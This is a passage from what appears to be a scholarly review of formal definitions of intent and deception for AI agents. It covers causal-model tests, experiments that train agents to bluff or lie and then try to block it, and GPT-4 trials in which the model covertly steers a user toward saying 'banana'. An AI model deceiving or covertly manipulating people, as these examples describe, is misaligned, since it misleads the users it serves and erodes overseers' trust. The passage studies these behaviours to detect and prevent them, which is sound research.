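Whether an agent intended an outcome can also depend on which variables the model includes. In one version of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before reaching five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the agent intended to hit him but not to kill him, because the collision is what stops the trolley. If a single variable covers both, the agent intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using the single variable if the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. Under this rule, a defendant would have an interest in claiming that he could imagine the man surviving.

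*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) applies the definition to the plane bomber. The payout is worth 100 to him, going shopping for the day instead is worth 1, and the deaths have some negative value k. Bombing the plane gives him 100 + k. If we guarantee the payout, shopping gives him 101, which is more, so he intends to affect the payout. If we guarantee only the deaths, shopping gives him 1 + k, which is less, so he does not intend them.

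Ashton therefore adds a definition of oblique intent. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if its probability is above some threshold, either overall or given that the intended outcome happens. The conditional test covers deaths from a bomb with only a 1.5% chance of going off, since they are certain if the plan works. The definition also implies that the owner obliquely intends not to go shopping, which is odd but harmless.

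Ashton's other worry is harder to dismiss. To guarantee the payout without the bomb, we have to assign a utility to a world in which the insurer pays for a plane that never exploded. This is another comparison with a world that breaks the model's equations, and it is not obvious how to find out how much the agent would value such a world.

### The user who falls asleep

Ward and colleagues object to the requirement that an intended outcome be the best one possible. Suppose a user of their system that recommends comedy or drama sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which scores even higher than ordinary watching. The system cannot influence whether this happens.

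The example has no figures, so suppose that sleeping scores 2, watching 1 and not watching 0, and that the user falls asleep one time in ten. Matching the user's taste then scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 on average, and always showing the wrong thing scores 0.2. If we guarantee the results of matching, showing the wrong thing also scores 1.1, so the system intends to affect what the user does. The best possible result is that the user falls asleep. Under the 2018 definition, the system therefore intends the user to fall asleep, even though it cannot affect whether they do. It does not intend the user to watch, even though it matches the user's taste to get them to watch.

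Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed part of this problem. They write that it sounds strange to say someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the top prize, and that "hopes" would be a better word. They also suggest counting all reasonably good outcomes as intended, not just the best. That would add watching to what the system intends, but it would not remove sleeping.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

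Ward and colleagues keep the 2018 definition of intending to affect a variable and replace the other one. They build up their version in steps:

- An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that other action just as good.
- If the agent has several reasons, we may guarantee a set of outcomes together. The agent intends each of them, provided that no smaller part of the set would be enough.
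- If chance plays a role, we guarantee the outcomes only in certain settings, and again use no more settings than we need.

Ward and colleagues illustrate the last step, which is the new one, with a spy who signals to enemy submarines in order to send them into a minefield, which may be to the east or the west. He intentionally causes them to go east in the settings where the mines are in the east. If his signal is lost and the submarines happen to enter the minefield anyway, he does not intentionally cause that.

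In the formal definition, the agent follows policy π, and a reference set contains other policies that it could have followed. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of O in setting e if there are a set of variables **Y** that includes O, a set of settings for each variable in **Y**, with e among those for O, and an alternative policy π̂ in the reference set such that

E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU(**Y**_π | W)]

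and no smaller choice of variables or settings will do.

The left-hand side is the agent's expected total utility under its actual policy, π. The right-hand side is its expected total utility under the alternative policy, π̂, with one change. W lists the chosen settings for each variable in **Y**, and in those settings the variable takes the value it would have had under π. In all other settings, it follows its own equation. Ward and colleagues call this a contextual intervention. If the inequality holds, π's only advantage over π̂ was that it produced these outcomes in these settings.

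For the recommender, it is enough to guarantee that the user watches in the settings where the user is awake, since showing the wrong thing then also scores 1.1. Guaranteeing this while the user is asleep would add nothing, because the result would be the same anyway. Minimality therefore excludes those settings, so the system intentionally causes the user to watch only when the user is awake.

### Fire, surgery, charity and coffee

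Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would have no reason to light the fire if we guaranteed the payout anyway, but he would still have one if we guaranteed only the destruction of the car. So he intended the payout and not the loss of the car, although he knew the fire would cause both.

A surgical robot removes a brain tumour from a patient who would certainly die without the operation and has a low chance of surviving it. If the patient lives, the robot intended that outcome, because it would have had no reason to operate if survival were guaranteed anyway. The robot did not intend the death if the patient dies, because guaranteeing death would not make withholding surgery any more attractive.

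Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. Suppose each benefit is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3, so donating leaves her 3 ahead. Keeping her money would leave her 2 ahead if she were guaranteed one benefit anyway, and 4 ahead if she were guaranteed any two. Any two benefits are therefore a minimal set that makes keeping her money better than donating. Each benefit belongs to such a set, so she intends all three. The mailing list is worth nothing to her and never belongs to a minimal set, so she doesn't intend to join it.

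A robot that fetches coffee has to stop people from switching it off, get beans and work the espresso machine. The robot could skip any step that somebody guaranteed, so it intends every step, including staying switched on. AI safety researchers call such steps instrumental goals because the agent pursues them only as means to something else.

The definition does less well on an example that Beckers suggested to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. If a student studies, she loses 1 unit of utility but gets good grades, worth 10, which will get her a job, also worth 10. Studying therefore gives her 19. Not studying gives her 20 if we guarantee the grades, because the job follows from them, but only 10 if we guarantee just the job. Guaranteeing the grades is enough to make not studying the better choice, so minimality excludes the job, and under the definition she does not intend to get it.

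Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reported this as a problem for their definition. Ward and colleagues do not discuss it, but their definition has the same minimality condition and so gives the same result. The 2018 solution is to add a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment, which separates what she values about good grades from their use in getting a job. She then intends both. As with the lamp and the ranch vote, the variable is added after somebody has noticed that the definition gives the wrong answer.

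### Ashton's requirements

Ashton lists twelve requirements for a legal definition of intent that could apply to algorithms. Ward and colleagues summarize seven of them and claim that their definition meets all except the one about side effects, which they leave out on purpose.

| Requirement | Does the 2024 definition meet it? |
|---|---|
| The agent foresees the result as an effect of its action | yes |
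| The result must be foreseeable but need not be likely | not always |
| What counts is the agent's own view of causes and chances | yes |
| Intent does not depend on success | only if we look beyond the actual setting |
| An agent that intends an end intends the necessary means | yes, in the coffee example |
| An agent can obliquely intend side effects | no |
| Intending a future result requires a commitment to act | yes, since the agent commits to a policy |

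The third requirement explains a story by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, but he is so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's own model the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, so he did not intentionally kill either of them with the car.

The second requirement is meant to stop people from escaping blame because their actions were unlikely to succeed. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss should still count as intending to kill if he hits. He does under the 2024 definition, because the chance of a hit is his only reason to fire.

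But suppose a marksman never misses, even in the strong wind that blows one day in a hundred. The death adds 1 to his utility and firing lowers it by 0.1, so firing gives him 0.9. If we guarantee the death only on calm days, not firing gives him 0.99, which is already more than he gets by firing. No minimal set therefore includes the windy days, so a killing on a windy day is not intentional. Yet if the model leaves out the wind, every killing is intentional. Because firing lowers his utility, not firing can match it without the death being guaranteed in every setting, so unlikely settings get left out. It seems better to count every setting in which guaranteeing the outcome makes the alternative more attractive.

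The fourth requirement is about attempts. In Ashton's example, police sell the bomber a dud, and he is still guilty of attempted murder. The 2024 definition applies to outcomes that happen in a setting, so it does not directly cover a death that never happened. We can still ask whether the bomber's policy would have intentionally caused a payout or an explosion in some setting he thought possible. This step is unnecessary under the 2018 definition, because an agent can intend to bring about an outcome that does not happen.

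Ashton's own definition of direct intent has a different weakness. It requires that the agent foresee the result and either aim for it or have had an alternative that was less likely to cause it. Read literally, this means the owner directly intended the passengers' deaths, since the owner could have left the bomb at home. The clause about alternatives was meant to help courts, which have to infer aims from conduct, but it removes the distinction between aims and side effects that the garage fire is supposed to illustrate.

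### Causes, incentives and behaviour

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model, under Halpern's modified definition of causation. An agent therefore cannot intentionally cause something it believes it cannot influence. The 2018 definition allowed this in the case of the sleeping user.

They also prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome of O only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the agent's decision through O to its utility. For any diagram with such a path, there are some equations and probabilities under which the agent does so. Everitt and colleagues found the same condition for an instrumental control incentive, which exists when every optimal policy would score differently if the agent could choose its effect on O separately from its other effects.

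Ward and colleagues conclude that their notion of intention corresponds to instrumental goals. The shared condition does not establish this, because it only means that the same diagrams allow both intention and control incentives. The plane owner has a control incentive on the passengers' deaths, because he would be better off if he could bomb the plane without killing anyone, but he does not intend the deaths. An auditor who finds the path that this condition requires can tell that the agent might want to influence a variable, but not whether it intends to or in which direction.

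All of this depends on the agent's own model and utilities, which an outsider usually cannot inspect. The behavioural version uses neither and treats an agent as a rule that gives a policy for each possible intervention on its environment. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy when we guarantee that outcome, again with as few variables and settings as possible. Ward and colleagues tried this version on GPT-4 and on game-playing agents.

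The two versions agree under two conditions:

- The agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it maximizes expected utility under every intervention.
- It follows π instead of the alternative π̂ only if π is strictly better.

The proof relies on the fact that guaranteeing what π already causes does not change π's score. If the agent then switches to π̂, π̂ must score at least as high as π, which is the inequality in the definition.

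The other condition deals with ties between policies. If a recommender shows addictive content to make the user watch, and we guarantee that the user will watch anyway, all its policies do equally well. It might then keep showing the same content, and an observer would miss the intention. The definition also risks attributing intentions too widely. A thermostat turns off the boiler if we guarantee a warm room, so under the definition it behaviourally intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the better we can describe the system as rational.

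### Did Suzy mean to break the bottle?

Ward and colleagues do not test their definition on preemption, so the following calculation is new. Suzy gains 1 unit of utility if the bottle breaks and loses 0.2 by throwing a rock. Billy throws with probability 0.1 whatever she does, and if both throw, her rock arrives first. She has to decide without knowing whether he will throw.

| Suzy's policy | Billy absent (0.9) | Billy throws (0.1) | Expected utility |
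|---|---|---|---|
| Throw | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do not throw | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Do not throw; break guaranteed only where Billy is absent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Do not throw; break guaranteed only where Billy throws | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Suzy throws, because 0.8 is more than 0.1. If the bottle were guaranteed to break in the setting where Billy is absent, not throwing would be better for her. Guaranteeing the break in the setting where he throws adds nothing, so the only minimal set of settings contains just the one where he is absent. If Billy does throw, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle as she hoped, but under the definition she did not intentionally cause it to break.

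In that setting, the bottle would have broken without her. The definition excludes any setting in which guaranteeing the outcome changes nothing, so it amounts to a but-for test when the outcome is the agent's only reason for acting. The proof that intention implies causation also relies on a but-for test. Suzy's throw is a cause under Halpern's definition only if we hold another variable fixed, but Ward and colleagues hold nothing fixed in their proof. They don't need to if, as they argue, an outcome that would have happened anyway never passes their test for intention.

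Adding variables that record whose rock hits the bottle solved the problem for causation, but it does not help with intent. Guaranteeing that Suzy's rock hits makes no difference to her utility in the setting where Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so under the definition she did not even hit the bottle intentionally.

The best defence of the verdict is that it concerns Suzy's reasons. If she had known that Billy would throw, she would have stayed at home and got 1 instead of 0.8. The case where Billy throws therefore gives her no reason to throw, just as the sleeping user gives the recommender no reason to match anyone's taste. A defender can add that Suzy still threw intending to break the bottle, since she intentionally breaks it in the nine cases out of ten where Billy is absent.

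This is a fair account of her reasons but a poor basis for a verdict of guilt. Suppose a gunman kills somebody, and a second gunman, whom he knew nothing about, fires a moment too late. Whether the first gunman killed intentionally would then depend on the second. Another of Ashton's twelve requirements, not among the seven, is that we judge intent as it was when the agent acted, so any two gunmen with the same beliefs, aims and conduct should have the same intent.

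They do under the 2018 definition, and so do the two Suzys, because the definition does not refer to the actual setting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case of preemption from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which Jones poisons Smith while Black stands ready to persuade Jones to shoot Smith if Jones does not poison him. They conclude that Jones intends the death even if he is certain that Black would succeed, although their measure then assigns him no blame for it. The conclusion about intent needs a further assumption, such as that Jones would rather poison Smith than shoot him. If Jones is certain that Smith will die and does not care how, not poisoning Smith is already just as good, so nothing counts as his reason under the definition.

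One could repair the 2024 definition by splitting it into two tests, which would give the usual verdicts for Suzy and the gunman but the wrong one for Louis. The first test is whether the agent's policy intentionally caused this kind of outcome in any setting that the agent thought possible. The second is whether the action caused the outcome in the actual setting, by whatever definition of causation we prefer. Louis passes both, because he set out on a drive that was meant to end in his uncle's death, and the drive caused that death. The split would lose the single definition's link between the outcome and the way the agent expected it to come about.

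The proof also contains an error. Suppose that Billy throws only if Suzy does not, and that she values his not throwing at 0.5, perhaps because she wants to keep him out of trouble. Throwing gives her 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, and not throwing gives her 1. If we guarantee only the break, not throwing still gives her 1. If we guarantee only that Billy does not throw, it gives her 0.5, because the bottle survives. If we guarantee both, it gives her 1.5. So she intends both outcomes, including the break, although the bottle would have broken whatever she did.

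Ward and colleagues state as a corollary that this cannot happen. Their theorem is still true, because Suzy's throw is an actual cause of the bottle breaking if we hold fixed that Billy did not throw. A correct proof would hold the agent's other intended outcomes fixed in the same way. This also means, however, that Suzy intentionally breaks the bottle if she cares about what Billy does, but not if she only wants it broken.

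### Later work on intention

Work from 2025 and 2026 questions other parts of the approach. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, without learning a model of their environment. It starts from the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which a person intends a result if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Reward can plausibly stand in for wanting, but it is harder to find a counterpart for belief, because an agent without a model does not represent what its actions lead to. The subjective definition therefore cannot be applied to such an agent, though the behavioural one still can.

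Other researchers define intention without structural causal models. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines it for agents in Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. The paper notes that researchers still don't agree on a formal definition, and that a well-known textbook by Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown called the attempt to formalize intention "the road to hell".

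*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition but keeps only its first step, which asks whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome were guaranteed. Alice gives to charity for three benefits and would still give if any one of them were guaranteed, so by this test she intends none of them. The paper also applies the test to design, counting an outcome as intentional if it is the reason for an algorithm's architecture. That seems to concern what the designers intended, which may differ from what the system learned to pursue.

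In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, then averaging the scores to decide how much oversight it needs. They say nobody has yet validated this method. The average can hide a very low score on one criterion, since a system with no foresight and full marks on everything else scores 3.2, in the second-highest of five levels. The score also describes the system in general, so a court could not use it to determine whether the system meant to destroy Alice's car.

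Lawyers may not need a definition that captures what goes on inside the agent. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that courts infer intent, impute it and sometimes invent it to allocate blame and manage risk, and that legal intent has never been just a description of someone's mental state. On this view, a court could treat the gunman with the unseen rival as having killed intentionally, and the 2024 definition would be one piece of evidence about his reasons.

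## Defining deception between agents

A definition of deception needs everything that a definition of intention needs, plus a second agent whose beliefs can be false. In the traditional philosophical definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* discusses, to deceive people is to make them believe something false, intentionally, while knowing or believing that it is false. Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt turned this idea into conditions on a structural causal game in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). An agent S deceives an agent T about a claim φ if:

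1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

The first condition uses the test that Ward and colleagues refined in 2024, namely whether another policy would have been just as good for S if the outcome had been guaranteed. S can deceive without saying anything false, for example by making a true statement, staying silent, or packing a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief.

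The 2023 definition differs from the traditional one in two ways. It requires S to intend to influence T's decision rather than T's belief, and it requires only that S lack the belief that φ, whereas the traditional definition requires S to believe that φ is false. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is dangerous. On the traditional definition he does not deceive her, since he does not believe that the bridge is dangerous. The philosopher Thomas Carson weakened the condition to cover such cases, and the 2023 definition follows him.

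### Reading belief from behaviour

Under this definition, T believes φ if T acts as it would after observing that φ is true, and would act differently after observing that φ is false. Gertrude counts as believing that the bridge is safe if she crosses it, would also cross after learning that it was safe, and would turn back after learning that it was dangerous. If a fire behind her would make her cross either way, we can't identify any belief about the bridge from her behaviour. Condition 2 then fails, so by the definition of deception nobody can deceive her about the bridge.

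*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* restates the definition and calls this "acceptance" to avoid claims about what goes on in a machine's mind. It also reports that an agent cannot believe both φ and its opposite, and cannot have a false belief about something it observes. The second result follows from the test. If φ is false and the agent observes this, it already acts as it would after observing that φ is false. If it would act differently were φ true, the first half of the test fails; otherwise, the second half fails.

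The test assumes that we can tell what an agent would do after an observation it never made. It also doesn't account for how confident the agent is. A traveller who is certain that a bridge is safe and one who thinks it 90% likely may both cross, and the test attributes the same belief to both.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a similar approach. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. The rival view is that a belief requires some internal structure that represents the claim, such as a sentence in a language of thought. If that is right, two agents could behave alike but believe different things, and no behavioural test would reveal the difference.

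### A bluff in a war game

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies the definition to a game with two agents, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this before choosing to attack or hold back.

T scores 1 for attacking a weak S or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. S scores 2 if T holds back, plus 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. If T attacks only when S retreats, S's options are worth the following:

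| S's policy | Strong (0.9) | Weak (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Defend if strong, retreat if weak (honest) | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Retreat if strong, defend if weak | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Always retreat | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

So S always defends. T learns nothing from what S does, and its expected payoff is 0.9 from holding back and 0.1 from attacking. Since S never retreats, T loses nothing by planning to attack if S did. The two policies therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

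Suppose S is weak and defends, and T holds back. To check condition 1, we compare S's policy with the honest one. If we guarantee that T holds back when S is weak, the honest policy scores 3 whether S is strong or weak, which beats the 2.9 that S's policy scores. Guaranteeing this when S is strong changes nothing, because T holds back then anyway. A weak S therefore intentionally causes T to hold back.

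Condition 2 holds because T would also hold back after observing that S was strong, and would attack after observing that S was weak. T therefore falsely believes that S is strong.

Condition 3 holds because S observes its own type and so cannot falsely believe that it is strong. (Sahbane and colleagues instead write that S does not believe it is weak, which is the wrong claim to check.) But S defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour does not identify any belief about its strength. Condition 3 would hold in the same way for an agent that did not know how strong it was.

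*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* restates the definition and adds that a deceptive algorithm would behave differently if φ were true. S would behave the same way, so the bluff is not deception on that wording. An algorithm that tells everyone the same thing whatever the facts would not count as deceptive either.

It is also debatable whether S has fooled T. T knows that weak agents defend, and it gives S a 90% chance of being strong before and after seeing S defend. The bluff only stops T from learning the truth, which a retreat would have revealed. Philosophers call this negative deception, and some think that keeping people in ignorance is not deception. The behavioural test does not distinguish ignorance from error here, because T has to choose an action, and holding back counts as believing that S is strong.

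### Training the bluff away

Sahbane and colleagues trained S by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error, while T kept its equilibrium policy. They compared ordinary training with two methods of preventing deception:

- Path-specific objectives remove the arrow from S's decision to T's during training, so S cannot learn to influence T.
- Shielding starts from a policy known to be safe. When training finds a better policy, the shield goes through every setting and checks the three conditions, with the current policy as the alternative. The new policy replaces the current one only if no setting contains deception.

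They also used a second game, in which S can gain only by influencing T. S sees a number X, which is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and reports a number to T, who bets on X. S gains when T is right. One time in ten, though, S would gain more if T bet on the next number up (0 follows 2), so S then does best by lying. T still does best by following the reports, since they are right 90% of the time.

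| Training | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | deceptive, highest reward | deceptive, highest reward |
| Path-specific objectives | honest, best honest reward | not deceptive, learns nothing |
| Shielding | honest, best honest reward | honest, best honest reward |

In the war game, S does what suits its type once its link to T is removed, and this happens to be the honest policy. In the betting game, removing the link means that nothing S does affects its reward. T would win every bet with an honest S and 90% of bets with the liar, but only a third without any information, so in this game the safeguard leaves T worse off than the deception does.

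Sahbane and colleagues present the experiments as a proof of concept. Both games last one step and can be solved by hand. Checking every setting would soon become impractical in a larger game, and nobody knows whether shielding reliably finds good policies.

The shield also needs a safe policy to start from, but a calculation with the paper's payoffs shows that it can miss deception even then. Suppose training starts from always retreating, which misleads nobody into thinking that S is strong. The shield then compares always defending, worth 2.9, with always retreating. Even if we guarantee that T never attacks, always retreating is worth only 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1, because strong agents prefer to defend. Avoiding an attack is therefore not a sufficient reason for S's choice, so the check finds no intent and the shield allows the bluff. The shield would have caught the bluff if training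 had started from the honest policy.

### What the conditions exclude

The intent condition is supposed to exclude accidents. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but he thinks she means C. S. Lewis. If she doesn't care whether he goes, she does not intentionally cause his decision, so she does not deceive him.

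But suppose Steffi wants company and mentions the talk so that Paul will come. He comes, but would have stayed at home if he had known which Lewis the talk was about. She has intentionally caused his decision, he has a false belief, and she does not share it. All three conditions hold, although she misled him by accident. The definition excludes accidents only when the speaker does not intend the decision that the misunderstanding produces.

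Condition 3 excludes speakers who share the listener's false belief. Steffi might wrongly think there is no talk on Friday and tell Paul so. She would have told him something else if she had known better, so she counts as believing what she says. The same condition separates deception from persuasion, in which the speaker acts as though the claim is true.

This works less well for a speaker who would have said the same thing anyway. A car seller inspects an engine, wrongly concludes that it is sound, and tells the buyer so, but he would have said this whatever he had found. His behaviour does not identify a belief about the engine, so condition 3 holds. Whether he counts as deceiving the buyer then depends on the reference set, as the verdict did for the shield. If the alternative is to say nothing, he also intends the sale, so he counts as deceiving the buyer about a fault he does not know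 exists. If the alternative is to report what he found, he would have said the same thing in this case, so the intent condition fails.

The case is simpler when the listener ignores the message and the speaker knows this. If T never attacks, its decision is the same under all of S's policies, so S cannot intentionally cause it. However, Ward and colleagues assess intentions in the agent's own model, which may be wrong. A weak S that wrongly expects T to attack if S retreats will defend to prevent the attack. T would have held back anyway but still has its false belief, so all three conditions for deception hold even though this looks like a failed attempt. Sahbane and colleagues avoid this problem by using one game for both the agents' beliefs and the facts.

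### Two sellers and one lie

The definition of intention fails when the outcome would have happened anyway, and so does the definition of deception, which depends on it. The following case and its numbers are new. Two sellers own a car together, and its engine is cracked. The buyer will buy if at least one of them says the engine is sound, but would refuse if he saw the crack. Each seller gains 1 from a sale and loses 0.2 by lying. Each is at the garage on a random half of days, and neither knows whether the other is there.

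For a seller who is present, lying is worth 0.8 and saying nothing is worth 0.5, because the other seller will make the sale if he is present too. So both sellers are ready to lie. One day both are present, and the buyer hears the same lie twice and buys the car.

As with Suzy's throw, guaranteeing the sale makes a difference only on days when the other seller is out. With that guarantee, saying nothing is worth 1, which is more than lying, so neither seller intentionally caused the sale on the day when both were in. The buyer has a false belief that neither seller shares, and he acted on two deliberate lies. But by the 2023 definition neither seller deceived him, although either one would have if the other had stayed at home.

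We could treat the two sellers as one agent. If both had kept quiet, there would have been no sale, so the pair does intend the sale. Treating them as one agent is reasonable if they are a firm, but not if they are strangers who happen to tell the same lie.

One possible repair is to require that the deceiver intend the belief, as the traditional definition does, and to add a variable for whether the buyer thinks the engine is sound. This gives the right answer for Steffi, because in her own model of the conversation Paul understands her, so she cannot intend him to misunderstand. But it does not fix the buyer's case. When both sellers are present, either one is enough to make him believe the lie, so guaranteeing the belief makes no more difference than guaranteeing the sale.

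The repair also extends the definition to deceptions that lead to no action. For example, somebody boasts to a stranger on a train, who believes the boast but never has occasion to act on it. Most people would call that deception, so the change is arguably an improvement. However, an auditor could not infer the stranger's belief from his behaviour and would need some other way to establish it.

The other repair replaces but-for dependence with actual causation, using the two tests suggested for the gunman. A seller would deceive the buyer if his policy intentionally causes a sale in some setting he thought possible, and his lie was an actual cause of the actual sale. The equation for the sale has the same form as the forest fire's, so each lie is a cause under the original and updated definitions, and part of a cause under Halpern's modified one. If parts of causes count, both sellers deceive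 the buyer under all three. Under the modified definition, an employee who repeats whatever his boss says would still not count as a deceiver, for the same reason that the obedient follower was cleared.

The repaired definition also admits a new kind of case. Suppose there is only one seller, and the buyer assumes that the engine is sound unless a mechanic has warned him, which happens on half of all days. If the seller lied, the buyer would believe him despite a warning. The seller does not know whether the buyer has been warned, so he lies as a precaution. In fact the buyer has not been warned, and he would have bought the car without the lie.

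The equation and the payoffs are the same as before, with "no warning" in place of the second seller's lie. Any version of actual causation that counts the two sellers as deceivers therefore counts this one too, although his lie changed nobody's mind. According to Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, making people keep a false belief is deception only if they would otherwise have given it up. A weaker version, which requires only that the lie make them less likely to give it up, would count this lie. The same problem arose with the antidote in unpoisoned coffee. Adding a variable for whether the lie overcame a warning would distinguish this case from that of the two sellers.

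| Case | Likely judgment | 2023 definition | Intending the belief | Actual causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steffi wants Paul's company | no | deception | no | deception |
| The boast on the train | deception | no | deception | no |
| Two sellers, one lie | deception | no | no | deception |
| The needless lie | disputed | no | no | deception |

The two repairs are compatible. A definition that required S to intend the belief and S's act to be an actual cause of it would match the likely judgment in the first three cases. It would count the needless lie as deception and drop the behavioural test of belief.

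### Deception without intent

Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, leave intention out. They build on the theory of animal signals, which classifies a signal by its effects. A signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

- The receiver's action benefits the sender, or could.
- The action is a rational response to what the receiver believes.
- That belief does not match the sender's own.

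Both sellers meet these conditions on the day both are in, because the conditions concern who gained and what the buyer believed, not what would have happened without the lie. The weak S in the war game also meets them. An auditor applying the definition does not have to work out which policies an agent would have preferred if some outcome had been guaranteed.

However, the definition also counts Steffi's accident as deception, because she gets the company she wanted. To exclude lucky mistakes, such as an invented reference that happens to impress a user, Chen and colleagues add three signs that a signal is strategic: it becomes more likely as the benefit from sending it grows, it recurs in similar situations, and controlled interventions show that it affects what the receiver believes and does. The first two require a record of similar cases, so they cannot settle whether a single statement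 was deceptive. The third brings back the but-for test, which misses the deception when two sellers lie, because silencing only one of them changes nothing.

This definition also depends on a mental state, the sender's belief. It compares the receiver's belief with the sender's rather than with the truth. If a seller wrongly thinks a sound engine is cracked but tells the buyer it is sound, and the buyer believes him, the seller counts as deceiving the buyer even though the buyer's belief is true. He does not under the 2023 definition, which requires φ to be false.

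*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives an example of why intent matters in defining deception. A system tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and does not admit it, and an observer who sees only that result could call the system deceptive. But nothing in the system selects the false report for its effect on anybody. Under the 2023 definition, only the intent condition excludes this system. Conditions 2 and 3 can both hold, because a user may well believe the report and the report does not depend on whether the system traded.

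Shkolnikov concludes that purely behavioural definitions can be useful for classifying risks but are too coarse to explain why a system misled somebody. A regulator counting the buyers a garage misled can therefore use a definition without intent, but a court deciding whether a particular seller set out to mislead would need an intent condition, and a better one than the condition that clears both sellers.

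## Testing language models for intent and deception

A tester can apply the behavioural definition of intent to a trained system by changing the scenario so that the suspected aim comes about whatever the system does, then checking whether its behaviour changes. In 2024, Ward and colleagues applied this test to agents that play a video game and to OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

### Coins, ambulances and bananas

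In the game CoinRun, the player has to collect a coin while avoiding enemies. The player starts at the left end of the level, and the coin is normally at the right end. Other researchers had trained one agent on such levels and another on levels with coins in many different places. When they put a coin directly in front of the first agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so by the test it had not intended to get the coin. The second agent stopped heading for the end when a coin was close by, so by the same test it had intended to get the coin.

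This only approximates the definition, because moving the coin makes it easy to get, while the definition requires that the agent get the coin whatever it does. The coin might also have been one of several reasons for the first agent's behaviour, like Alice's three reasons for giving to charity. To rule that out, a tester would have to guarantee the coin together with every combination of other outcomes. Ward and colleagues accept that this is infeasible, and conclude only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

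The tester changes the scenario for GPT-4 by adding to the prompt. Ward and colleagues count the model's policy as changed if its answers differ in meaning.

| Scenario | Addition | GPT-4's answer | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who may be having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is already on the way | Changes from "get help, don't treat yourself" to recommending aspirin | It intended the user to get help |
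| GPT-4 has instructions to make the user say "banana"; the user asks about breakfast | The user suggests a banana | Stops hinting at bananas | It intended "banana" |
| The same | The user suggests an apple | Keeps hinting | It did not intend "apple" |
| The same, but the user will say "banana" only after "monkey" | The user says "monkey" | Goes on to hint at bananas | It intended "monkey" as a means |

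The banana trial is the most convincing because the user's message itself brings about the outcome. The apple prompt serves as a control. It has the same form, and GPT-4 kept hinting, so GPT-4 did not stop in the banana trial just because the user had named a fruit. The ambulance sentence only reports an outcome, and nobody tested it against an equally long sentence that brought no help, such as "My brother is already on his way home."

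Ward and colleagues show one exchange for each prompt. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise research on scheming by AI systems for relying on single examples like these. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were excited when a chimp called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but they did not work out how often apt signs would occur by chance. Summerfield and colleagues want studies to include control conditions and test against a more mundane explanation.

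The mundane explanation for GPT-4's behaviour in the banana trial is that it follows instructions. This is compatible with intent, because under the definition, a system that adapts its behaviour to carry out an instruction intends the result. But the trial doesn't show what GPT-4 would pursue without instructions.

### The user who already knows

In another trial, a user asks GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it does. When the user adds "I already know how to make C-4", GPT-4 refuses. Read naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user how to make explosives.

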